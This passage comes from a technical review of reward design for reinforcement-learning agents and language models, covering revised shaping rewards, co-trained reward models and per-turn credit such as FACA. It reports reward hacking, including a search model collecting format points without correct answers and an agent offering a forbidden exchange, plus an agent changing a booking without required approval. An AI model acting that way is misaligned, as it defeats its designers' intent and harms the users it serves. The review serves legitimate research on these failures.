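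The agents learned with QMIX, an off-policy method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and another network combines these estimates into a value for the team. Keddouri and colleagues trained teams for 100,000 episodes, with five random seeds for each of four conditions. One condition had no shaping, and in another the language model issued new weights before every episode, a deliberately extreme case. The other two used the remedies described earlier. One moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards each new suggestion, and the other froze them for long phases.

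The experiments used two other environments. In Level-Based Foraging, agents can pick up food only if enough of them lift it together, and an episode counts as a success if they collect at least one item. In SMAC 3m, three soldiers fight three others in a simplified version of the game StarCraft II.

| Environment | No shaping | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights | Weights frozen in phases |
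|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| SMAC 3m | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The failure in Simple Spread was consistent, with all five runs scoring between 11.7% and 18.0%. Smoothing and freezing both beat the unshaped team by a statistically significant margin but did not differ significantly from each other. In Level-Based Foraging, constantly revising the reward did no visible harm. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the danger of unstable guidance depends on how well the agents do without shaping. If they almost never succeed, any guidance helps, but if they already succeed fairly often, unstable guidance can do more harm than good.

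In another experiment, Keddouri and colleagues started with a trained Simple Spread team that succeeded 80% of the time. In each of three separate runs, they gave the team a new instruction, fixed the resulting reward weights and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0% with the instruction about rushing to landmarks, 0.5% with the one about avoiding collisions and 0% with the one about coordinating as a team.

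### Does the explanation fit the results?

Keddouri and colleagues proposed four mechanisms but did not test them separately. The analysis below is this report's own and compares each mechanism with the settings and results they published.

Their first mechanism, the residual from a potential that changes within an episode, cannot have played a part, because the weights changed only between episodes. However, the shaping rewards cancel fully only if the final potential is zero, and Keddouri and colleagues do not mention final states. If they gave the last state its ordinary potential, and the learner treated the 25th step as the end, each Simple Spread episode left a bonus of 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78 times that potential, which changes the task. For example, the instruction to rush to landmarks put most of the weight on each agent's closeness to its nearest landmark, and three agents crowding around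 the same landmark would do well on that feature. This could explain why the team stopped covering all three landmarks, but success also fell to zero with the instruction about coordination, which put most of the weight on covering every landmark. A leftover bonus could also have contributed to the gains from smoothed and frozen weights, by changing the objective in a helpful direction.

The second mechanism is the mixture of old and new rewards in the buffer of 5,000 episodes. As explained earlier, these rewards average out to a potential unless the mixture differs between kinds of move. For example, if half the stored episodes give coverage a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the agent learns from an average weight of 2. Individual rewards still vary around that average, which makes the value estimates noisier.

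This noise was small compared with the task reward. When Keddouri and colleagues applied ten instructions to the same trained team, the total reward per episode varied by about 0.8 points, while the task return was −31.7. But small errors can matter when actions are close in value. Shaping rewards averaged about 5% of the task reward, which would be about 0.06 per step in Simple Spread. The trained team's average margin, normally the gap between an agent's best and second-best action, was 0.027. The comparison is rough because QMIX rescales the agents' estimates.

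The other two mechanisms are that the correct values keep changing and that the learner's targets become unstable. Both can occur even if every episode is consistent, because an update may combine a stored reward computed from one potential with a value estimate that reflects others. QMIX also takes this estimate from a copy of its network that it refreshes only every 200 episodes.

Old rewards, moving values and outdated estimates could therefore all be causes, but several results fit these explanations badly. For instance, smoothing does little to keep old rewards out of the buffer. After a change of instruction, the smoothed weights move 97% of the way to their new values within 16 episodes, while the buffer still holds thousands of older episodes. Smoothing mainly removes random variation between the language model's outputs for the same instruction. That variation should have been small,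 because the model ran at a low temperature, which makes its outputs more repeatable. Keddouri and colleagues do not report how much the weights varied.

They tried six amounts of smoothing in Simple Spread, with one run each. The table's second column is calculated assuming that the model's answers vary independently from one episode to the next. Without smoothing, the value in that column would be 100%.

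| Share of the distance moved per episode | Random variation left | Best success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 63.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Success does not fall as the second column rises, as it should if variation in the weights caused the failure. The run with the least smoothing ended at 85%, while a run with much more smoothing ended at 42%. Single runs are weak evidence, but the late declines are large. Elsewhere, Keddouri and colleagues describe their main results as best-checkpoint figures, the highest score each run reached. Such figures would hide late declines. They would also mean that the teams with constantly changing weights never got above 18%, so those teams failed to learn the task rather than learning it and then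 losing the skill.

The learning method also mattered. Keddouri and colleagues repeated the Simple Spread experiment with VDN, which adds up the agents' estimates instead of combining them with a network. With the same buffer and shaping, constant revision lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%, much less than the spread between runs. With smoothed weights, success was 81.6%. Old rewards alone are therefore not enough to cause the failure, which must also depend on something about QMIX.

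The fine-tuning result is even harder to attribute to constant change, because the reward weights changed only once. Keddouri and colleagues do not say whether they kept the old buffer. If they started with an empty one, it contained no old rewards, and the team of agents may have overfitted to its first few new episodes. Repeating the fine-tuning with the original reward weights would show whether the new instruction or the restart caused the damage.

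The main experiments also lack a condition with fixed weights, so the 12-point gain in Simple Spread could have come from revising the weights smoothly or simply from having a reasonable potential. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that they tested only one environment at each level of unshaped success, so other differences between the environments could explain the pattern. Unshaped success also depends on the learning method. In Level-Based Foraging, unshaped teams succeeded 0.1% of the time with QMIX but 49.6% with VDN, though most of the shaped VDN runs there failed to finish.

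They propose varying the buffer size and the frequency of revision. Recomputing the stored shaping rewards after every revision would be a more direct test. If agents then learned Simple Spread despite new weights every episode, old rewards would be the main cause of the earlier failure to learn.

### Potentials that improve as the agent explores

Müller and Kudenko recompute stored rewards in their work with simulated robot arms. Every 4,000 steps, their vision-language model compares 20 pairs of images, and a network learns the potential from all the comparisons so far. A run of a million steps therefore produces about 250 versions of the potential. The replay buffer holds 200,000 steps, so without recomputation it could contain rewards from about 50 versions at once.

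The agents learned well despite these revisions. The task reward was 1 for each step on which the object was in its target position and 0 otherwise, and many agents trained only on this reward never found the target. Shaping sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two of them. In five runs of pressing a button and five of opening a window, the shaped agents came close to the best policy within about 200,000 steps. Progress was slower and less reliable in a more realistic kitchen.

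A comparison with an older method, RL-VLM-F, shows how much the form of a revised reward can matter. RL-VLM-F learns from the same kind of judgements, but Müller and Kudenko added its learned score directly to the task reward instead of using it as a potential. This worked about as well on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

The model's judgements were poor. It was right 48.5% of the time for opening a door and 47.7% for opening a drawer, slightly worse than always choosing the same position. In the four tabletop tasks, it preferred whichever image came second in at least 80% of comparisons. To study the effect of such errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer with a set probability. In 20 runs per setting, answers that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. Answers that were mostly wrong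 slowed it at first, but the agents learned the task even when every answer was wrong.

These results show that an off-policy agent can tolerate many revisions. They don't show that the revisions helped, because Müller and Kudenko did not test a potential that they stopped updating partway through. They also warn that frequent changes may hinder convergence. The changes may also have been smaller than those in Simple Spread. Every comparison concerned the same goal and remained in the training data, so each new version probably differed less from the one before. A new instruction, however, can move a weight from 0 to 5 at once.

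### Retraining the reward model alongside the policy

Developers of language models have traditionally revised rewards between training runs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes roughly weekly updates at Anthropic. People compared answers from the latest models, and the researchers trained a new preference model, a reward model that learns from such comparisons. They then used it to train a new policy, so the reward stayed fixed within each run. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) follows the same pattern over three rounds, restarting the policy from the original checkpoint each time.

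Bai and colleagues updated their preference model because a policy trained to score highly writes better answers than most of those the preference model was trained on. Even their final preference model was less accurate at comparing such answers. It agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from early models but only 67% of those between answers from the latest ones.

To test whether newer comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from early models. The other's came in equal parts from early models, early models whose best answers a preference model had selected, and the updated policies. People clearly preferred the second policy, so updating the reward model helped even without extra data. However, the reward did not change while either policy was learning from it.

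*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward within a run. The policy and reward model are trained together on attempts the current policy has just made. The reward model scores each step three times, giving +1 or −1 each time. As in OpenClaw-RL, the policy's reward for the step, R, is the outcome plus the average of these scores.

The outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model judges each step three times, and the reward for each judgement is R times that judgement. Suppose an attempt fails, and the judgements of one step are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 0.33, so R is −0.67. The two positive judgements each get a reward of −0.67 and the negative one gets +0.67, so the reward model becomes more likely to judge that step negatively. If all three judgements agree, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, because it learns by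 comparing the three.

With these weights, the outcome always determines which judgements the reward model learns to repeat. This ties the reward model to something neither model can change. But it also teaches the reward model to criticise sensible steps in failed attempts, at least until it has seen similar steps in successful attempts.

Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the policy received the same kinds of reward but the reward model stayed fixed.

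| Tasks | Fixed reward model | Reward model trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, familiar kinds of task | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Operating a computer, new kinds of task | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Household tasks in a text game, familiar settings | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Household tasks in a text game, new settings | 59.3% | 61.8% |

The gain on familiar computer tasks was only about three tasks out of 230, so only the text game provides much evidence that training the reward model helped the policy. The reward model itself improved more clearly. In the text game, its agreement with a stronger model about which steps were good rose from 47.0% to 52.4%. When Wang and colleagues also adjusted task difficulty during training, the policy's success on the familiar household tasks rose to 60.2%.

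They also varied the weight given to the reward model's own average judgement in its training. Quadrupling that weight, so that the average could outweigh the outcome, slightly improved the model's assessment of individual steps but slightly worsened its predictions of the final outcome. Another policy learned better from the trained reward model's judgements alone than from outcomes alone. A reward model may therefore need verified outcomes while it is learning, but not necessarily when it later trains a policy.

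### Rewriting the reward to fix its weaknesses

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) revise the structure of the reward as well as its parameters. They use GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on creative writing and roleplay, where no program can check the answer. The reward is a network of components that the system can rearrange. One component may give a continuous score for quality, another may apply a checklist, and a third may subtract points for particular flaws.

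Every five updates, an agent based on GPT-5.4 examines the policy's recent answers and their rewards. It looks for weaknesses in the current reward, such as high scores for poor answers or scores so similar that GRPO can learn little from them, and proposes several revised rewards. The system rescores those answers with the current reward and each candidate. It adopts a candidate only if the candidate corrects the weakness without spoiling the scores of good answers or making all scores too similar. Otherwise, it keeps the current reward for another five updates.

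In a writing run, for example, the agent detected that answers containing unfilled placeholders and word-count labels still received high scores. At update 15, the system added a component that multiplies the ordinary score by a number no greater than 1. If an answer's ordinary score is 0.8 and it scores 0.5 on this component, its reward is 0.4. Li and colleagues list ten adopted revisions and four rejected ones up to update 70.

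In the most informative test, a new run used EvoRS's final reward, unchanged, from start to finish. The scores below are averages from three language-model judges, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Reward revised throughout | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final reward used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the scoring criteria revised | 56.6 | 61.2 |
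| A candidate adopted even if none was an improvement | 56.8 | 63.9 |

In roleplay, training with the final reward alone did not help, even though the policy that had learned under its earlier versions improved by almost 5 points. This may be because the later revisions addressed faults that only a partly trained policy has, while the earlier versions were better for teaching the basics. The last row suggests that the option to reject a revision also helps.

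These are the best available figures on the effect of revising a reward within a run. However, Li and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling test items, which does not capture variation between training runs. The gaps in writing scores are less than a point and could easily come from that variation. A fixed reward designed from the start to cover both early and late faults might also do better than one tailored to the end of a particular run.

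### What separates success from failure

| System | How often the reward changed | Old rewards | Fixed source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keddouri and colleagues, constant revision | Every episode | Reused unchanged | Team's task reward |
| Müller and Kudenko | Every 4,000 steps, or about 8 to 14 episodes | Recomputed | Reward for reaching the target |
| RLAnything | Every update | Not reused | Verified outcome |
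| EvoRS | At most every 5 updates | Not reused | None during training |
| Bai and colleagues | About weekly, with a new policy each time | Not reused | None within the training reward |

The systems differ most clearly in how they treat old rewards. Only the first system trained its agents on rewards computed under outdated versions, and only that system failed badly. But the same practice caused little damage with VDN or in Level-Based Foraging, so it raises the risk of failure but doesn't guarantee it. A designer can avoid the risk by recomputing stored rewards or by training the agents only on fresh attempts. Language-model developers mostly train on fresh attempts already, though *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists several newer methods that replay older answers. If the reward changed, these methods would need to recompute the rewards for those answers.

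How often the reward changes matters less than Keddouri and colleagues suggest. RLAnything changes its reward model at every update without failing, although each change is probably small. EvoRS makes larger changes but leaves at least five updates between them and tests each one first. The size of the changes may matter as much as their frequency, but nobody has varied either while keeping everything else the same. Long phases with a fixed reward are still a sensible default for off-policy agents, since they worked in all three of Keddouri and colleagues' environments.

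A fixed source of reward, such as a verified outcome, keeps a changing reward tied to the task. It did not prevent the failure in Simple Spread, where the task reward never changed. Some methods have no fixed source. *RoiRL* (2025) describes one that rewards a language model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. If six out of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer earns the reward. If training later shifts the majority, an answer that used to earn nothing starts to earn the reward, without any new information about the problem.

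A milder version of this problem arises when a judge compares each new answer with other answers from the current policy. As the policy improves, the same answer wins fewer comparisons and receives a lower reward. *RRC* (2026) argues that this drift makes training less stable, and recommends comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference model. This keeps the standard constant, but the judge can still be wrong. EvoRS also lacks a verified outcome, so its agent must detect when the reward no longer measures good writing. If it fails to, training could proceed smoothly towards the wrong goal, which is harder to notice than a success rate of 15%.

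The strength of the unrevised signal also seems to matter, but the evidence comes from only three environments. Teams that almost never succeeded without shaping gained a great deal even from unstable guidance, while teams that succeeded three-quarters of the time had much more to lose. Another explanation is that the five features agree more in some environments than in others. In Level-Based Foraging, most possible weights probably draw agents towards food, so successive versions of the potential favour similar moves. In Simple Spread, a potential that emphasises speed may favour quite different moves from one that emphasises avoiding crowding. A designer could check for this before training by scoring the same recorded steps under several instructions and counting how often the shaping rewards change sign.

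## Which signal credits the right step in a long task

Supporters of outcome rewards think many long tasks need neither shaping terms nor language feedback. If a program can check whether the agent succeeded, they would reward success and let the agent make many attempts. A helpful step turns up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training should make it more likely even though nobody judges the step itself. No one has to write a potential or interpret a customer's reply, and the agent trains on the same measure the designer will use to judge it.

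### Training on the final database

Microsoft's training experiment with ThinkingBox, published in autumn 2026, is good evidence for this view. ThinkingBox is the system behind the benchmark of business workflows in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The benchmark has 507 tasks, and every one of them has a set of pass-or-fail checks on the final database. Thirty tasks also check the agent's last message. The reward is the product of the checks:

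V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Each check counts as 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if not, so a single failed check makes the whole reward 0.

In one task described in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the language model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of GRPO on other tasks, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts.

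Average success over the whole benchmark rose by 9 points.

| Domain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03% | 67.91% |
| Car insurance | 47.85% | 56.45% |
| Hotel booking | 53.41% | 62.69% |
| IT support at a bank | 47.88% | 62.40% |
| IT and HR support at a consultancy | 45.69% | 54.51% |
| All tasks | 51.70% | 60.78% |

The trained model's average was higher than the 58.31% scored by GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model in general. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. However, the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an article from a Korean programmers' forum. Training therefore made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, but did not widen the range of tasks it could do.

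It is unclear how much the training tasks differed from the test tasks. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's announcement says the two sets came from different domains, while the code's documentation says they were different tasks from the same domains.

### When every attempt has the same result

To choose the training tasks, Microsoft's researchers ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and estimated its chance of success. They dropped the tasks that it would probably solve less than 8% or at least 90% of the time, which left 187. During training, the model made eight attempts at each task. If all eight had the same result, the trainer replaced them with attempts at another task.

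These precautions matter because a group of attempts with identical results gives GRPO no training signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight have the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success | Groups of eight that teach the agent nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |

At a 1% chance of success, the agent needs about 13 groups, or roughly 100 attempts, to get one group with mixed results. If it never succeeds, more attempts don't help.

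Microsoft's results with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fit this pattern. The model's success rate rose from 19.90% to 41.89% in retail, but by only about one percentage point in the bank and the consultancy, where it had started at 1% to 2%.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had the same problem with long agent tasks. Its starting model failed most of them even with several attempts, so the pass-or-fail reward gave it too little to learn from. The company first trained the model on examples, then gave a separate reward for each criterion instead of a single pass-or-fail reward.

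The trainer could split up ThinkingBox's verdict in the same way, since it consists of separate checks. An agent that changed the address but forgot the jacket would then score higher than one that did nothing. This helps when all the attempts fail, but every turn within an attempt still gets the same credit.

For tasks that have no verifiable outcome, *CM2* (2026) breaks down what the agent should do in each turn into yes-or-no questions, which a judge answers by pointing to evidence in the conversation. These criteria are detailed, but CM2 assigns the resulting rewards sparsely to keep training stable.

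### How quickly do mistakes in credit average out?

Defenders of outcome rewards can argue that unfair credit evens out over many attempts, because a sensible step that occurs in a failed attempt will also occur in successful ones. The number of attempts this takes depends on how much the step matters to the outcome.

Suppose a stock check raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. With about 18 attempts that include the check and 18 that don't, the expected difference is twice its standard error, which is usually enough to notice. If the check raises the chance only from 50% to 60%, reaching the same ratio takes about 200 attempts of each kind. A long task may contain dozens of steps with such small effects, and the effects change as the agent improves at the rest of the task.

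The hotel booking is an easy case because the agent always fails if it changes the room without approval. Outcome rewards should work well for mistakes like this and less well for those the agent can often recover from, such as asking a slightly confusing question early in a conversation.

### Credit from the customer's next message

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (August 2026) keeps the outcome reward but adds a signal for each segment of the conversation. Its method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), defines a segment as everything the agent does between two user messages, including tool calls. The user's next message determines the segment's score, f.

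| The user's reaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives the information requested, agrees, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Stays vague, or the reaction has no valid label | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, objects, or changes their mind | −1 |

Attempt k gets an outcome advantage, A_k, calculated as in GRPO. FACA also compares the reaction to segment q with the reactions to the same-numbered segment in the other attempts:

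B_{k,q} = (f_{k,q} − mean of f for segment q) / (standard deviation of f for segment q)

If all the reactions to a segment are the same, or only one attempt gets that far, B is zero. Every token the agent produces in the segment then gets the advantage:

A_k + 0.5 × B_{k,q}

The calculation below uses the four attempts at the jacket order from the beginning of this report, with invented reactions. In the first segment, the agent asks the customer to identify herself. She does so in attempts 1 to 3 but doesn't understand the question in attempt 4. In the second segment, the agent proposes the changes. She agrees in attempts 1 and 3 and objects in attempts 2 and 4. She should have objected in attempt 3 too, but she doesn't notice that the order number belongs to someone else.

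| Attempt | Outcome advantage | First reaction | Credit for first segment | Second reaction | Credit for second segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Made both changes | 1.73 | +1 | 2.02 | +1 | 2.23 |
| 2. Changed the address only | −0.58 | +1 | −0.29 | −1 | −1.08 |
| 3. Edited a stranger's order | −0.58 | +1 | −0.29 | +1 | −0.08 |
| 4. Ran out of turns | −0.58 | −1 | −1.44 | −1 | −1.08 |

The confusing question in attempt 4 now gets a far larger penalty than the clear ones in attempts 2 and 3. The credit for attempt 2 is also more sensible, because most of the penalty falls on the proposal that left out the jacket. But in attempt 3, the proposal to change a stranger's order gets almost no penalty.

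If attempt 1 had also failed, all the outcome advantages would be zero and the agent would learn only from the reactions. It could still learn to ask clearer questions, but it would also learn to propose changes to the stranger's order, since that segment would get +0.5.

### Results on nine sets of tasks

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, playing the customer. They compared FACA with ordinary GRPO, using the same starting models, tasks and simulated customer for both. They trained three agents with each method at each size and tested every agent on nine sets of tasks from τ-bench and its two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench.

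| Tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ airline | 28.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| τ retail | 52.2% | 43.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| τ² airline | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| τ² retail | 46.5% | 54.4% | 69.0% | 62.3% |
| τ² telecom | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| τ³ airline | 39.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| τ³ retail | 50.0% | 53.5% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
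| τ³ telecom | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |
| τ³ banking | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Average | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |

Every FACA agent had a higher average than its counterpart, but most of the gain comes from telecom. Without the two telecom sets, the average rises from 35.9% to 38.6% for the smaller model and only from 43.7% to 44.0% for the larger one. FACA agents scored lower in three of the six retail comparisons, even though they had trained on retail tasks.

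The researchers suggest that telecom customers' reactions are unusually informative. A customer with slow mobile data has to change the settings on her own phone and report what happened, so her next message often shows whether the agent's instruction worked. A shop's customer cannot see the database where most of the work happens, so she may agree to a mistake, as in attempt 3.

Single agents trained with each method were also tested on two unfamiliar kinds of interaction. On Pare-Bench, where an assistant has to offer help on a phone without being asked, FACA raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 15 out of 143 with the smaller model and from 15 to 19 with the larger one. On Co-Gym, where the agent and the user work on a shared document or data set, most scores improved slightly, but some travel-planning scores fell.

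### What caused the gain?

The researchers trained the smaller model with altered versions of the signal to test whether the content of the reactions mattered. Each row shows one training run.

| Reaction credit | Average over nine sets | Average over telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Unaltered, weight 0.5 | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Unaltered, weight 0.1 | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
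| Random positive and negative scores | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed, so that objections earn credit | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Shifting the reactions by one segment or randomising them removed the whole gain. The gain therefore depends on matching each reaction to the segment that preceded it, and extra variation in the advantages is not enough to produce it. Each row comes from a single run, which is weak evidence for small differences. However, the averages of the three smaller FACA agents in the main comparison ranged only from 39.4% to 41.2%, which suggests that results vary little between runs and that chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 5 points.

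FACA distributes credit within an attempt and also provides a signal when all attempts in a group have the same result, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. During FACA training, 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger model's had identical outcomes. The outcome-only agents learned nothing from such groups, whereas Microsoft's trainer would have replaced them. Comparing FACA with outcome-only training that replaces these groups would show how much of the gain comes from crediting the right step.

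The telecom failures also point to a narrower explanation. In one pair of the larger agents, the FACA agent solved 73 τ² telecom tasks that the outcome-only agent failed. In 68 of these, the outcome-only agent made so many errors that the test ended. In one such task, both agents tried to use tools on the customer's phone that only the customer could operate. The FACA agent stopped after two rejected calls and gave the customer instructions instead, while the outcome-only agent continued until its fifth rejected call ended the conversation.

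Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting a single recurring mistake. A small hand-written penalty for every rejected call might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test one.

### Labels that real customers do not supply

For every turn in FACA, the simulator writes a customer's message and a private label for it, such as "confirm" or "challenge solution". The agent sees only the message. The training program reads the label, so FACA does not have to work out what the message means.

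Real customers don't label their messages, so a deployed system would need a model to infer their reactions from the text. OpenClaw-RL's judge does something similar, but as Saito and colleagues found, such models are often bad at recognising dissatisfaction. The researchers list working from visible messages and testing with real users as future work.

Even a correct label can be misleading. A customer who objects may be reacting to a correct refusal, and one who changes her mind may do so for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent can also earn +1 by asking for information it doesn't need. Comparing segments with the same number causes further errors, because the third segment may be about identification in one attempt and payment in another.

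### How the added credit can favour the wrong action

The researchers state that the reaction credit is not potential-based. The best policy for the agent's training signal may therefore differ from the best policy for the task. They keep the credit's weight at 0.5 so that the outcome usually has more influence, but the two policies can still differ.

Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to refuse an exchange. Customers object when it refuses and agree when it offers the exchange. In a group of eight attempts, the agent refuses in four and offers the exchange in the other four. All four attempts with an offer fail. Only one attempt with a refusal succeeds, because the agent makes an unrelated mistake later in the other three.

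| Action | Average outcome advantage | Credit from reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the exchange | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Offer the exchange | −0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The update makes the forbidden exchange more likely, although refusing is the only way to succeed. If the agent had completed the rest of the task correctly after every refusal, the outcome advantages would be 1 and −1, and the update would make refusing more likely. The risk of reinforcing the wrong action is therefore greatest when the agent is still bad at the rest of the task, which is also when it most needs extra guidance.

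### What a hand-designed potential would need

A designer could avoid this danger by counting completed subgoals. For the jacket order, the potential could rise by 0.2 each time the agent identifies the customer, opens the right order, checks the stock, gets her confirmation or saves the changes. The agent would then lose no reward for refusing an exchange, however much the customer objected.

Someone has to write such a list, and a program that checks each item, for every kind of task. The trainer has the correct final database, so it can work out which order is the right one. The state must include the checklist, and the potential must return to zero at the end of the conversation.

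The choice of subgoals matters too. In the telecom conversation, a natural list would be the four settings the customer had to change and a speed test. The outcome-only agent got all four settings changed before the rejected calls ended the conversation. Counting completed subgoals would have given it the same score as the FACA agent until the last step. To score it lower, the designer would have needed to notice the rejected calls and lower the potential after each one.

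Plain GRPO cancels potential-based shaping, so the trainer also has to compute credit separately for each turn. Several methods do this, with different effects. In the failed attempt below, with γ = 1, the agent opens the right order but then switches to a stranger's.

| Turn | Potential before the turn | Potential after the turn | Shaping reward for the turn | Total reward from this turn to the end |
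|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the customer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Opens the right order | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Switches to a stranger's order | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Saves the changes there, and the conversation ends | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The shaping reward for each turn credits the right steps. But if the trainer uses only that column, the agent ignores the later consequences of its actions, and the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy. The total in the last column includes those consequences, but it always equals the outcome reward minus the potential before the turn, so it does not depend on whether the turn completed a subgoal.

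The usual solution is to train a critic to estimate future rewards. A turn's credit is then its reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. At first this credit comes mostly from the potential, but as the critic learns, its estimates correct the designer's mistakes. This method gives step-by-step credit and keeps the guarantee, but it requires training the extra model that GRPO was meant to avoid.

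*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement for agents that operate websites, but learns the potential from successful attempts. A separate critic estimates the chance of final success. Because the potential changes as the agent improves, it must meet the conditions for potentials that change during training.

A language model can also supply the order of the subgoals. *STO-RL* (2026) uses one for agents that learn from stored attempts, with the potential:

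Φ = −(t / T) × (1 / k)

Here t is the current step, T is the maximum number of steps, and k rises as the agent advances through the list of subgoals. If T is 20 and the agent is at step 10 with k = 1, the potential is −0.5. Reaching the next subgoal on the following step raises the potential to −0.275, while making no progress lowers it to −0.55. The formula encourages speed as well as progress. It suits tasks with a natural order better than customer service, where a customer may confirm the new address before or after the agent checks the stock.

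### Few direct comparisons

Few tests appear to compare hand-written, learned and outcome-only rewards on the same long task, at least for language-model agents. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) sets out to compare reward structures systematically, using a language model to judge intermediate steps, and notes that earlier studies with per-turn rewards had not explored such a comparison in detail.

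Hand-written step rewards are nevertheless common. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes one system that rewards an agent for calling functions in the right order and tracking the state correctly, and another that scores the format, searches and code in each turn. Designers typically add such rewards at the end of each turn and the outcome reward at the end of the task.

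Most available experiments compare one new signal with outcome-only training. OpenClaw-RL's step rewards and the written critic of Hong and colleagues both outperformed it, but neither experiment included a hand-designed potential. Qian and colleagues compared two ways of generating reward code.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) compares hand-written and learned rewards more directly, using simulated robots that move through mazes by way of intermediate goals. The usual hand-written reward is based on the straight-line distance to the next goal, which is misleading if there is a wall in between. Zhang's method records which places the robot has moved between and trains a network to recognise places that are closely connected. Adding this learned signal to the distance reward improved two existing methods but roughly doubled the running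 time. The signal came from the robot's movements, so the experiment does not show whether language would have helped.

The telecom tasks would suit a fuller comparison. Researchers could train the same model with outcome rewards alone, replacing groups in which every attempt had the same result. In separate sets of runs, they could then add a penalty for rejected calls, a subgoal potential with a critic, or the customer's reactions. If the penalty alone matched FACA, the reactions would mainly have served to reveal a fault that a designer could have fixed with one line of code.

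## How agents exploit each kind of reward

An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a high reward without doing what the designer intended. For example, an agent rewarded for customers' reactions can learn to offer a forbidden exchange because customers agree to it. The weakness an agent exploits depends on where the reward comes from. A hand-written term rewards anything that fits its literal wording, and a learned reward model makes mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data. If the reward comes from a conversation, the agent can also influence the person who gives it.

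### The literal wording of a hand-written term

The agent that rode a bicycle in circles exploited a bonus for moving towards the goal, and the pass-rate reward that COBALT's designers rejected taught models to stop at partly correct programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a newer case, a language model that searches for information and cites its sources. Its reward was the sum of points for searching, citations, the right format and a correct answer, so the model could collect most of the points without answering correctly.

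The training score and the accuracy on held-out questions rose together at first, but accuracy later fell to about 20% while the score kept rising. The developers doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again, so they blamed the structure of the reward.

Suppose searching, citing and formatting earn 0.2 each and a correct answer earns 0.4. A model that always collects the first three but is right only 20% of the time averages 0.68. A model that is right 30% of the time but collects half of the other points averages 0.42. If the designer gives the smaller bonuses only for correct answers, the averages become 0.20 and 0.21, so the more accurate model scores slightly higher. However, a model that never answers correctly then gets no reward, which is the problem the bonuses were meant to solve.

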